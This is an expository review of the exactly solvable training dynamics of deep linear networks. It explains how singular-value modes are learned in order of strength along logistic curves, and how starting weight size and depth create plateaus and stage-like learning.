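# Timescale separation in solvable models of neural network training

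## Linear networks, singular values and plateaus before 2013

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how the error on the examples changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Progress is often uneven. The error may stay nearly flat for thousands of steps, drop sharply, and go flat again. One possible reason is that the network learns one part of the task almost completely before it starts on the next, which theorists call timescale separation. For a few simplified networks, they can solve the training equations exactly, or prove theorems about them, and so work out when the network will learn each part.

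The simplest of these is the deep linear network. An ordinary network alternates between multiplying its input by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. A deep linear network keeps the matrices and drops the nonlinear functions. Its output for an input x is W₂W₁x with two matrices and W₃W₂W₁x with three, and the number of matrices is the depth D. A network of depth 2 has one hidden layer, which consists of the intermediate values W₁x.

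Depth adds nothing to what a linear network can compute, because a single matrix, the product of all its weight matrices, computes the same function. Linear networks of any depth cannot compute some very easy functions, such as exclusive-or, which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear function that outputs 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must output 2 for (1, 1), where the task requires 0. Depth does change the course of training, though. The output is linear in x, but it depends on a product of weights, so the equations that govern the weights are nonlinear. Baldi (1988), in *Linear Learning*, defended the model on this ground, taking the architecture as given and asking what happens while it learns.

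Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) later made a broader case for solvable models in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that deep linear networks reveal phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks, much as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to calculate, gave physicists intuition about other systems. They largely accept the objection that these models are primitive compared with large language models. They expect that building up to language models will take considerable time, and that theories of single pieces, such as how to set the learning rate as a model grows, will be useful sooner. They also acknowledge that no unified solvable model yet exists that is nonlinear in both its weights and its data.

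The comparison with the oscillator somewhat overstates how widely linear networks apply. The oscillator is so useful because almost any smooth system close to a stable equilibrium behaves like one, but no comparable theorem relates linear networks to language models. The nearest result is more limited and concerns one common nonlinear function, tanh, which is almost linear near zero. A tanh network with small enough weights therefore behaves like a linear network until the weights have grown.

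### The data as a set of modes

Most of the theory uses the squared loss L, half the squared distance between the target y and the network's output, averaged over the examples. It also replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, the limit as the learning rate goes to zero. Training then follows a differential equation in which each weight's rate of change is minus the derivative of L with respect to that weight. Time t corresponds to the number of gradient descent steps multiplied by the learning rate.

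For a linear network, the inputs and targets enter this equation only through the input correlation matrix Σ, which is the average of xxᵀ over the examples, and the input-output correlation matrix C, which is the average of yxᵀ. Structure in the data that does not affect these averages has no effect on training, which is a second limit of the model besides its inability to represent nonlinear functions. When all input directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the inputs are whitened and Σ is the identity matrix. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, assume whitened inputs because C then contains everything about the data that matters for learning.

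Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions and stretches each by its own factor. The singular value decomposition of C gives these directions and factors. For example, if C has rows (3, 3) and (1, −1), it maps the input (1, 1) to (6, 0) and the input (1, −1) to (0, 2). The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. Both inputs have length √2, so the stretch factors are 6/√2, about 4.24, and 2/√2, about 1.41. These factors are the singular values. A pair of input and output directions is called a mode, and its singular value is the mode strength s. Here the sum of the two input components predicts the first output component three times as strongly as their difference predicts the second.

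Modes can be easy to interpret. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a small table of four living things and their properties as an example. One mode separates the canary and the salmon from the oak and the rose, and weaker modes separate bird from fish and flower from tree.

### One layer, one rate

With a single weight matrix W, gradient flow on the squared loss reads

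dW/dt = C − WΣ.

This equation is linear, and its solution is standard. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, state it for any input correlations. Write M = CΣ⁻¹ for the ordinary least-squares fit. Then

W(t) = M + (W(0) − M) e^(−Σt).

Along a principal direction of the inputs with variance λ, the gap between the current weights and their final values shrinks as e^(−λt). The gap halves by t = 0.69/λ, and a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as long. So a single layer can have widely separated timescales too, if the inputs are badly scaled. But the rate depends only on the inputs, not on how well a direction predicts the output.

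Whitening removes even that difference. Let u be the mode amplitude, the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. Starting from zero, every mode follows

u(t) = s(1 − e^(−t)).

Each mode reaches 63 percent of its final amplitude at t = 1 and 95 percent at t = 3, whatever its strength. In the example above, the two amplitudes are 2.68 and 0.89 at t = 1, and their ratio stays at three to one throughout. Adding depth changes this baseline, in which all modes converge at the same rate and there is no plateau because the error falls fastest at the start.

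With a second layer the equations become

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Σ) and dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)W₁ᵀ.

The bracket is the same error term as before, but each layer's rate of change now contains the other layer as a factor. If both layers start small, they change slowly at first, however large the error, and speed up as they grow. The curve is then S-shaped instead of exponential, and its timing depends on s.

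The effect of this nonlinearity on training depends on the starting weights and the scale of the output. In the lazy regime, the network's internal features barely change, and training follows the same linear dynamics as a single layer with fixed inputs. In the rich regime, the features change substantially. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 30, its weights hardly move although the loss falls. When the multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the three directions of the target.

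### A landscape of saddle points

The smallest two-layer network has one weight in each layer, a and b, and with whitened input its loss is ½(s − ab)² plus a constant. Both derivatives are zero at a = b = 0, so the weights never change if training starts there. This point is not a minimum, because for s > 0 the loss falls if a and b grow together with the same sign and rises if they take opposite signs. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle point.

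Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, characterized all the points of zero gradient for two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is no wider than the input and output layers. They assumed invertible input correlations and distinct mode strengths, which random data satisfy with probability one. For whitened inputs, each point of zero gradient corresponds to a subset of the modes, no larger than the number of hidden units. The network represents the modes in the subset at full strength and the others not at all, and each included mode of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2. The global minimum includes the strongest modes, one for each hidden unit. All other subsets give saddles, so there are no other local minima.

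For the two-mode example, with two hidden units and targets that follow C exactly, the list is short:

| Modes represented | Loss | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | saddle |
| weaker mode only | 9 | saddle |
| stronger mode only | 1 | saddle |
| both | 0 | global minimum |

With ten modes and ten hidden units, there are 1,024 subsets of modes, and 1,023 of them correspond to saddles. The first row of the table represents a single point, where every weight is zero. Each of the other rows represents infinitely many settings of the weights, because doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves their product unchanged.

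So gradient descent on such a network cannot settle in a poor local minimum, but it can slow down near a saddle, where the gradient is small. Baldi and Hornik thought it unlikely that training would get stuck permanently. They cited simulations and the usual practice of computing each step from one or a few examples, which perturbs the weights. Baldi was more wary of the number of saddles. He noted that saddles with lower loss have fewer directions of escape. In the table, two modes are still available from the first row and only one from the third. He speculated that the number and spacing of the saddles met early in training could help to set the learning rate. The map alone doesn't show which saddles a run will pass, or in what order, because that depends on the initial weights.

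Baldi and Hornik stated that the main features of the landscape survive with more hidden layers, and Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for any depth and any widths. Deeper networks also have a kind of saddle that is harder to escape. With three scalar weights, the loss is ½(s − abc)², and all its first and second derivatives vanish at the origin. The loss falls only with the cube of the distance from the origin, so escape from nearby is much slower than at a saddle with downward curvature. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes the saddles for networks of any depth whose modes do not interact. At a saddle, each mode either has its full strength or has zero weight in at least two layers. If a mode had zero weight in only one layer, the derivative for that weight would be the product of the other layers' weights times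 the remaining error, and the weight would start to move.

### Plateaus in nonlinear networks

Meanwhile, people who trained nonlinear networks kept encountering plateaus. Saad and Solla (1995) gave the best early theory of one in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. In their model, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network from random examples, using each one once. When the number of inputs is very large, a few overlaps between the weight vectors of student and teacher describe the state of training, and these overlaps obey exact differential equations.

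When the student and teacher networks each have three hidden units, the error falls quickly and then levels off at a plateau, where all three student units are the same equal blend of the three teacher units. This state is an unstable fixed point. Small differences from the random start, with initial overlaps no larger than 10⁻¹², grow until each student unit specializes in one teacher unit and the error goes to zero. Saad and Solla calculated the height of the plateau and the time constant of the escape, which for large networks grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. They also found that the time spent on the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

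That is much of a formula for the plateau's length, but the length also depends on how uneven the random start is. The teacher units in this calculation were all equally strong, so the student units specialized at the same time. The result therefore did not show which part of a task is learned first when some parts are stronger than others. It also did not cover repeated passes over a fixed set of examples. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) write in *Neural networks*, a review of the statistical physics of learning, that work on training dynamics in the 1980s and 1990s was mainly limited to training that uses each example only once.

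Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, found a geometric source of plateaus. Splitting one hidden unit of the best two-unit network into two copies that share its outgoing weight gives a three-unit network that computes the same function and still has zero gradient. The copies can divide the weight in any proportion, so the single point becomes a line of such points. Under a condition on the second derivatives, one stretch of the line consists of local minima and the rest of saddles. Training on one example at a time then wanders along the minima until it reaches the saddles and escapes. In their simulation, the error of a three-unit network barely moved for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped steeply. They deliberately placed the starting weights close to the line, so the run shows that such a line can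 cause a plateau, but they left open whether such lines explain plateaus in general.

Their theorem also proves that nonlinear networks can have local minima that are not global, so linear networks are a limited guide to nonlinear ones. The theorem does not establish how much these minima matter in practice. Gabrié and colleagues cite numerical work from 2014 in which the high-error points of zero gradient in deep networks were typically saddles.

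Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived a closed-form solution for the training of linear networks. He approximated the input correlations by their large-sample, whitened form and started from balanced weights, meaning that the two layers carry equal weight along each hidden direction. The training equation then becomes a matrix Riccati equation, a nonlinear type with a known solution. Fukumizu wanted to explain overtraining, in which a network with more hidden units than the target needs does best on new data partway through training and then gets worse as the surplus units fit noise. His formula describes the whole weight matrix at once, and the time window he derived from it concerns the modes that noise creates. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues followed one mode at a time to explain what determines the time scales of deep learning.

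## The 2013 exact solution for one hidden layer

With whitened inputs, the training equations for a network with one hidden layer reduce to

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

The constant τ only sets the unit of time. If t counts training steps, τ is one divided by the learning rate.

These equations are hard to solve in general because their right-hand sides contain products of three weights, and each weight affects the growth of many others. Saxe and colleagues solved them for a special family of starting weights, then ran simulations to see whether networks with ordinary random starting weights behave in nearly the same way.

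### Coordinates that fit the data

The singular value decomposition writes C as USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions of the modes, the columns of U are their output directions, and the diagonal matrix S holds the mode strengths. Now describe the weights in these directions, by defining matrices A and B through W₁ = AVᵀ and W₂ = UB. Substituting them, and using UᵀU = VᵀV = I, gives

τ dA/dt = Bᵀ(S − BA) and τ dB/dt = (S − BA)Aᵀ.

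The form is the same, but with the diagonal matrix S in place of C. This step is valid because U and V only rotate the axes, and rotation, unlike stretching, doesn't change the path gradient descent takes.

Each column of A belongs to one mode. Call it a_α for mode α. It has one entry per hidden unit, which is the weight from the mode's input direction to that unit. Similarly, row α of B gives a vector b_α of weights from the hidden units to the mode's output direction. The dot product a_α·b_α is then the mode amplitude u. For two different modes, a_α·b_β measures leakage, the amount of input direction α that ends up in output direction β. The targets contain no such connection, so any leakage is an error. Apart from a constant, the loss is

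L = ½ Σ (s_α − a_α·b_α)² + ½ Σ (a_α·b_β)²,

where the first sum runs over the modes and the second over all ordered pairs of different modes.

### Cooperation and competition

In these coordinates the equation for a_α is

τ da_α/dt = (s_α − a_α·b_α) b_α − Σ (a_α·b_β) b_β,

with the sum over all modes β other than α. The equation for b_α is the same with the letters a and b exchanged.

Saxe and colleagues describe the first term as cooperation. It moves a_α towards b_α, and its counterpart moves b_α towards a_α, so the two vectors grow and align in the space of hidden units until their dot product reaches s_α. The remaining terms create competition between modes by pushing a_α away from the b vectors of all other modes, which reduces leakage.

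Competition is weak at first because each competitive term is a product of three small weights, while the cooperative term, roughly s_α b_α, is proportional to the weights. If two modes of strengths 4.24 and 1.41 share a hidden unit and all their weights are 0.01, the weaker mode's cooperative term is about 0.014 and its competitive term is 0.000001.

Once the stronger mode has grown, its two weights on the shared unit are about 2.06, the square root of 4.24. The weaker mode's weights on that unit still grow through cooperation at rate 1.41, but competition now shrinks them at rate 4.24, so they decay towards zero. The network can then learn the weaker mode only through other hidden units. If there are none, training ends with only the stronger mode learned, which is the global minimum that Baldi and Hornik found for a network with a single hidden unit.

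### A start without competition

Competition makes the equations hard to solve, so Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that remove it. They gave each mode its own direction r_α among the hidden units, perpendicular to all the others, and set a_α = a r_α and b_α = b r_α, where the numbers a and b can differ between modes. Every leakage term a_α·b_β then starts at zero. The cooperative term also points along r_α, so the vectors keep their directions and the competition stays at zero throughout training.

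These aligned weights are not a practical starting point for training, because constructing them requires first computing the singular value decomposition of C, which already solves the problem when the inputs are whitened.

Alignment requires the layers to match each other and to match the modes of the data. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* treats these two conditions separately. It proves that gradient flow preserves alignment when both hold. If the layers match only each other, gradient flow can destroy that match unless the weights are also balanced.

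Each mode now needs only two numbers:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

These are the equations of the smallest two-layer network, with one weight in each layer. The aligned network therefore trains as a set of independent two-weight networks, one for each mode.

A conserved quantity reduces the two variables to one. Multiplying the equation for a by 2a and the equation for b by 2b makes their right-hand sides identical, so a² and b² change at the same rate and a² − b² stays constant. Saxe and colleagues derive this from a symmetry: multiplying a by a constant and dividing b by the same constant leaves the product ab, and therefore the loss, unchanged. By Noether's theorem, a result from physics, a continuous symmetry of this kind implies a conserved quantity. In the plane of a and b, the weights follow a hyperbola until they reach the curve ab = s, unless they start with a =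 −b, in which case they move straight to the saddle at the origin and stay there.

Now assume that the weights are also balanced, so that a = b at the start and therefore at all later times. For the amplitude u = ab, the product rule gives

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

The same steps work for deeper networks, with a different power of u.

### The S-shaped curve

This is the logistic equation. While u is small, it grows exponentially and doubles every 0.35τ/s. As u approaches s, the factor s − u shrinks and growth stops. The amplitude rises fastest at u = s/2.

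Exponential growth from tiny weights is hard to see at first because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight. For s = 1 and a = b = 0.001, the error is at its largest, but each weight grows at a rate of only 0.001/τ. In a single layer with the same error, the weight would grow a thousand times faster.

To solve the equation, consider the ratio of what the network has learned to what is still missing, u/(s − u). Differentiating its logarithm gives

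d/dt ln(u/(s − u)) = 2s/τ.

So the logarithm rises in a straight line, and its slope is proportional to the mode strength. Solving for u gives

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)),

where u₀ is the amplitude at the start.

The learning times follow from the straight line. At half learning the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The logarithm started at −ln(s/u₀ − 1), so the half-learning time is

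t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

The ratio of the amplitude to its remaining growth rises from 1/9 at 10 percent of the final amplitude to 9 at 90 percent. This 81-fold increase takes a time of (τ/2s) ln 81, or about 2.2τ/s, regardless of the starting amplitude.

Saxe and colleagues estimate that a mode of strength s takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to grow from a small amplitude ε to within ε of s. Their 2018 paper compares this with the time for a network with no hidden layer, τ ln(s/ε), where strength makes little difference because it appears only inside the logarithm. With a hidden layer, the time is also divided by s, so a mode twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

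Rotating back to the original coordinates gives the network's overall matrix at any time, W₂W₁ = U diag(u)Vᵀ, where diag(u) holds the current amplitudes. For example, if C has rows (3, 3) and (1, −1), its mode strengths are 4.24 and 1.41. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 1, the half-learning times are 1.8 and 5.0. At t = 3, the top row of W₂W₁ is almost exactly (3, 3) and the bottom row is still close to zero, so the network computes the first output almost correctly while the second remains near zero.

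### Three modes and two starting sizes

The table shows how a mode's strength and starting amplitude together affect its learning time. The three modes have strengths 4, 2 and 1 and start at the same amplitude, with τ = 1. Each window runs from 10 to 90 percent of the mode's final amplitude.

| Mode strength s | Half-time from u₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Window | Half-time from u₀ = 10⁻² | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
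| 4 | 1.90 | 1.63–2.17 | 0.75 | 0.47–1.02 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 3.08–4.18 | 1.32 | 0.77–1.87 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 5.81–8.01 | 2.30 | 1.20–3.40 |

The smaller start produces timescale separation, meaning that no two windows overlap. When the strongest mode reaches 90 percent, the next one is at 0.3 percent. If the targets follow C exactly, the loss starts at 10.5 and plateaus near 2.5 and again near 0.5 as it falls toward zero.

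With the larger starting value, the network learns the modes in the same order, but the periods in which it learns them overlap. When the strongest mode reaches 90 percent, the next is already at 23 percent and the weakest is at 7 percent. The loss has no plateaus between the modes.

The modes are learned in order of strength, and the starting size u₀ controls how much time separates them. Dividing u₀ by 100 delays each half-time by about 2.3τ/s, which is 0.58 for the strongest mode here and 2.3 for the weakest, but doesn't change how long each transition takes. A small enough u₀ can therefore make the gaps between modes arbitrarily long. As the 2018 paper points out, the transition takes up a vanishing share of the total learning time as u₀ approaches zero.

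Separation makes training slower. A single layer reaches half of every mode at t = 0.69, earlier than any half-time in the table.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives a criterion for separate stages in a model with the same logistic curves. Training is stage-like if each mode reaches a fraction 1 − ε of its final value before the next mode reaches ε, where ε is small. With ε at 10 percent, the three modes in the table meet the criterion when u₀ is below about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

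The criterion is much harder to meet when strengths are close. For modes of strength 1.1 and 1, u₀ would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻²¹. With realistic starting weights, a network will learn two such modes more or less together, so not every data set produces a visible staircase.

The order also depends on the modes starting at similar amplitudes. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* points out that strongest-first learning is guaranteed only when the modes start at equal amplitudes, even if the weights are aligned and balanced. But when two modes' strengths are far apart, only a large difference in starting amplitude reverses their order, because the halfway time depends on u₀ only logarithmically. If the mode of strength 1 starts at 10⁻⁶, the mode of strength 2 must start below 2 × 10⁻¹², about 500,000 times smaller, to reach its halfway point later.

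### The formula and simulated networks

The derivation is exact for aligned weights, which nobody uses in practice. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared the logistic curve with two networks that started from small random weights, one linear and one with the nonlinear function tanh.

The training set had 32 input patterns, all perpendicular to each other, and each came with 1,000 features. The features came from a tree with five levels of branching. As the 2018 paper describes in detail, each feature starts at the root as +1 or −1 with equal probability and passes down the branches to the 32 leaves. On each branch it changes sign with a fixed probability, here 0.1. Leaves with a recent common ancestor therefore share most of their features. The networks had 32 hidden units, the learning rate was 0.0005, and the formula used u₀ = 10⁻⁶.

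For the linear network, the mode amplitudes come directly from the weights. A tanh network has no single matrix that maps input to output, so Saxe and colleagues calculated the correlation between its inputs and its actual outputs during training and measured how much of each mode that correlation contained. They plotted seven of the 32 modes. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both networks, which learned the modes in the predicted order along S-shaped curves.

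The simulated half-learning times did not exactly match the calculated ones. The paper measures the difference for each mode, as a fraction of the calculated time, over 100 random starts. It attributes the delay in the simulations to competition between modes, which the aligned start removes, and to the flattening of tanh for large inputs.

The experiment was a stronger test of the order of learning than of timescale separation. The 2018 paper's formula for such trees gives expected strengths of about 81, 56, 47, 38, 29 and 19, from the broadest level to the finest, when correlations are summed over the examples as in the 2013 paper. The half-learning times then range from about 225 to 880 passes through the data, but the 10–90 percent learning windows for strengths 56, 47 and 38 overlap, even with a starting amplitude of one millionth.

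The task also did not require a nonlinear network. A linear network can map 32 perpendicular inputs to any outputs, so the tanh network could succeed by behaving almost linearly. Saxe and colleagues wrote that the similarity between the linear and nonlinear networks was likely to depend on the problem. They expected their solution to be accurate early in training, but not after the network enters its nonlinear range.

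Nam and colleagues later applied the same curve to a task that a linear network cannot do. Their network received 32 random bits and had to output whether a group of three of them contained an odd or even number of ones. Extra inputs indicated which of five groups to use, and some groups came up much more often than others. All five tasks had targets of the same size, so task frequency replaced mode strength in the formula.

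The solvable model of Nam and colleagues has the five correct functions built in and learns only how much of each to use, through a product of two weights. A real network must also find the functions, which takes longer, so they slowed the model's predicted learning by a factor of 22, which they fitted to a network that learned one task alone. With no further fitting, the formula predicted when a network with one hidden layer would learn each of the five tasks. They speculate that the network learns the tasks far enough apart in time for them not to interfere. The experiment is good evidence that the logistic curve can describe a nonlinear network, at least when the task consists of separate parts, but it does not provide a way to calculate the factor of 22 in advance.

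### What each assumption does

Simon and colleagues reproduce the 2013 comparison in their review as the canonical example of sequential learning. They state the result for whitened inputs, an initialization aligned with the task, and gradient flow. The derivation above also assumes squared loss and balanced weights.

| Assumption | Its part in the derivation |
|---|---|
| Squared loss | The data enter only through C and Σ, and growth is proportional to the remaining error s − u |
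| Gradient flow | Training becomes a differential equation, and a² − b² stays exactly constant |
| Whitened inputs | Σ disappears, so the rotated equations contain only the diagonal matrix S |
| Aligned start | All leakage terms are zero, so each mode has its own equations |
| Balanced start | a = b, so one equation for u replaces two |

The assumption of balance is the easiest to relax, because a² − b² stays constant whatever its value. Call this constant c. The growth equation becomes

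τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u),

which Saxe and colleagues solve in an appendix. If c is small compared with s, the learning time is still roughly proportional to τ/s. A mode that starts at u = 0 then behaves much like a balanced one with u₀ = |c|/4, so an imbalance between the layers shortens the plateau just as a larger start does. If c is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant. The curve is then the simple exponential of a single layer, and modes with the same c converge at the same rate whatever their strengths. Small random weights usually give a small c, because a_α and b_α are random vectors with the same number of entries and so have similar lengths.

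The whitening assumption can also be relaxed if the principal directions of the inputs coincide with the modes' input directions. If the input variance along a mode is d, the equation becomes τ du/dt = 2u(s − d·u). The amplitude now ends at s/d, but its early growth rate is still 2s/τ, whereas a single layer's rate depends on d. When the two sets of directions differ, Σ mixes the modes and the equations no longer separate.

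The aligned start is the least realistic assumption, because random weights always contain some leakage. The 2018 paper argues that the leakage terms decay during training, so that the aligned solution remains a good approximation for small random starts. It supports this with simulations, and proofs about random starts came later.

Gradient flow requires a small learning rate. For weight updates after every example, the 2018 paper requires a rate much smaller than 1/(s₁P), where s₁ is the largest mode strength and P is the number of examples. The weights then hardly change during one pass through the data, so only averages over the examples matter. In full-batch training, a step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(s − ab)². Small steps therefore preserve a² − b² almost exactly, and weights that start exactly balanced stay balanced.

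Two papers from 2026 replace gradient flow with other training rules. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* adds the noise from calculating each step on a few examples. The stages remain, but the network takes longer to learn each mode. *To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses spectral gradient descent, which gives every direction of the gradient matrix equal weight. All the modes then grow at the same speed, and the weakest finishes first because it has the least to grow.

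## Depth and the size of the starting weights, 2013–2020

A network with more than one hidden layer still learns its strongest modes first, but the waiting times are very different. Saxe and colleagues extended their 2013 solution to any depth, again starting from aligned weights. Each mode then has one number per layer, a₁ to a_D, and its amplitude u is their product.

Gradient flow preserves balance at any depth, so numbers that start equal keep a common value a. Then u = a^D and

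τ du/dt = D u^(2−2/D) (s − u).

The exponent 2 − 2/D arises because the other layers' weights enter twice. The gradient for one weight contains the product of the other D − 1 weights, so that weight changes at a rate proportional to a^(D−1). The effect of this change on the output is also multiplied by the other weights, which gives a second factor of a^(D−1). Together the two factors give a^(2D−2), or u^(2−2/D), and summing the equal contributions of all D layers gives the D in front.

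The exponent is 0 for a single layer, 1 for D = 2, 4/3 for D = 3 and 3/2 for D = 4, and it approaches 2 as depth increases. At D = 2, a small amplitude grows exponentially from the start, at a relative rate of 2s/τ. At greater depth, the relative rate is small while u is small and rises as u grows, so the mode barely moves for a long time and then grows quickly. For D = 3 and u = 10⁻⁶, the relative rate is 0.03s/τ.

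### How long the plateau lasts

While u is much smaller than s, the last factor is nearly constant and the equation becomes τ du/dt ≈ D s u^(2−2/D). Integrating from u₀ to u gives

t ≈ (τ/2s) ln(u/u₀) for D = 2, and

t ≈ τ/((D − 2)s) × (u₀^(−(1−2/D)) − u^(−(1−2/D))) for D > 2.

The first term in the second formula soon dominates, so the plateau lasts about τ/((D − 2) s u₀^(1−2/D)), or τ/((D − 2) s a₀^(D−2)) in terms of the starting weight a₀ in each layer. Dividing a₀ by ten adds 2.3τ/s to the plateau at D = 2, but makes it ten times as long at D = 3 and a hundred times as long at D = 4. The slow escape at D = 3 and D = 4 is expected from a saddle where the second derivatives vanish as well as the first.

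In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) proved the same logarithmic and power-law dependence for small random weights in networks with one output. Only the layers that start small count towards the exponent. If m weights in a chain start small and the product of the others is about 1, the same integral gives a plateau whose length grows logarithmically as a₀ shrinks for m = 2, and is proportional to a₀^(−(m−2)) for m > 2, whatever the total depth. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) extended this rule to smooth nonlinear networks.

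The next table adds a third weight matrix to the earlier three-mode example, with the same 10–90 percent windows and τ = 1.

| Mode strength s | D = 2, u₀ = 10⁻⁶ | D = 3, u₀ = 10⁻⁶ | D = 2, u₀ = 10⁻² | D = 3, u₀ = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.63–2.17 | 24.7–25.0 | 0.47–1.02 | 0.84–1.15 |
| 2 | 3.08–4.18 | 49.2–50.0 | 0.77–1.87 | 1.50–2.30 |
| 1 | 5.81–8.01 | 98.0–100.0 | 1.20–3.40 | 2.58–4.59 |

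With D = 3 and the smaller start, the modes stay small for about 25, 50 and 100 time units. The transition then takes about 2 units for the weakest mode and less for the others, because its length is proportional to τ/s^(2−2/D) and does not depend on u₀. When the strongest mode reaches 90 percent, the next has grown only 8-fold, from 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 6,000-fold when D = 2.

The larger starting amplitude, u₀ = 10⁻², may matter more in practice. There the windows overlap for D = 2 but not for D = 3, and the third matrix delays the weakest mode by only about 1.5 time units. This amplitude is also easier to reach with three matrices, since each weight can start at 0.22 instead of 0.1.

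### Very deep networks on MNIST

These plateaus seem to conflict with an experiment in the 2013 paper, in which training time rose with depth at first and then levelled off. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks to classify MNIST images of handwritten digits. They used 15 depths, from 3 to 100 layers of units (D = 2 to 99), with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. They measured training time as the number of steps until the training error fell below a fixed threshold. At each depth they tried 20 learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ and kept the fastest. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to depth.

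The difference arises mainly because every network started from aligned weights with the same mode amplitude, u₀ = 0.001. The starting weight in each layer therefore had to increase with depth, from 0.03 at D = 2 to 0.5 at D = 10 and 0.93 at D = 99. If each layer had started at 0.03, the amplitude at D = 99 would have been about 10⁻¹⁴⁹, and training would never have left the plateau.

Gradient descent can't use the same learning rate at every depth, because the curvature of the loss at the solution grows as D s^(2−2/D) and the largest stable step shrinks accordingly. This cancels the factor D in the equation for gradient flow. With u₀ and the learning rate fixed, that factor would make the number of steps go to zero as depth increases.

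The remaining delay is finite at infinite depth but can still be large. Saxe and colleagues calculated that it grows in proportion to s/u₀, the ratio of a mode's final amplitude to its starting amplitude. For a single mode that starts at a thousandth of its final amplitude, with the learning rate set to one over the curvature at the solution, their formulas give about 7 steps to reach half the final amplitude at D = 2 and about 1,000 at infinite depth. They concluded that fast training of deep networks depends on starting with large mode amplitudes.

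When Saxe and colleagues scaled random weights in the usual way, so that each layer preserved the length of a typical vector, training time on MNIST grew with depth. The product of many such matrices strongly amplifies a few directions and shrinks most others, so most modes start with tiny amplitudes. Random orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, and training time did not depend on depth when the networks started from them.

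Depth can also speed up training after the plateau. Watanabe and colleagues studied the case where input variances and target coefficients both fall off as power laws. The loss then falls as a power of the time since the plateau ended. On hard tasks, where the target depends heavily on input directions with little variance, the exponent increases with depth. In one hard task it is 0.5 for a single layer, 0.67 for D = 2 and 0.75 for D = 3. On easy tasks the exponent is the same at every depth. They proved that the hard-task exponents also hold for weights of ordinary starting size, though deeper networks need more input dimensions before the effect is visible.

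### Steps in the limit of a vanishing start

For D = 2, Gidel and colleagues took the limit of vanishing starting weights by rescaling time. If each layer starts at e^(−δ), then u₀ = e^(−2δ) and a mode reaches half its final amplitude at about δτ/s, which grows without bound as the starting weights shrink. They therefore measured time in units of δ. With τ = 1, each half-learning time approaches 1/s in these units. The length of the transition stays fixed in the original units as δ grows, so it shrinks to zero in the new ones. In the limit, each amplitude is a step function that jumps from zero to its final value at 1/s.

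The example with strengths 4, 2 and 1 is already close to this limit at u₀ = 10⁻⁶, where δ is 6.9. In the new units, its half-learning times are 0.28, 0.53 and 1.00, compared with limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

On the plateau between the k-th jump and the next, the network computes the best fit to the data among all matrices of rank at most k, those with no more than k nonzero singular values. Stopping training there therefore gives a model with fewer components than the full solution. A single layer does not pass through these low-rank fits on its way to the full solution.

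Gidel and colleagues also allowed inputs that are not whitened, provided their principal directions nearly coincide with the input directions of the modes. They measured a mismatch, where 0 means the directions coincide, of about 0.03 for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.17 for ImageNet, a larger image collection. Their limit theorem requires the mismatch to shrink as e^(−δ² ln δ), which is about 10⁻⁴⁰ at δ = 6.9. The measurements support the assumption as an approximation, but real data don't satisfy the theorem's condition.

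Gidel and colleagues' main technical advance was to prove the sequence of steps for gradient descent with a finite learning rate η, in the case of no mismatch. The result for gradient flow does not carry over automatically, because standard arguments bound the difference between the two processes only over a fixed length of time, and here the training time grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. They instead bounded each amplitude from above and below at every iteration. Their proof requires η to be less than 1/(2s₁), where s₁ is the largest strength, and also small compared with the gaps between neighbouring strengths. For strengths 4, 2 and 1, an η below 0.125 is enough, but for strengths 1.1 and 1 the proof requires η to be below 0.05.

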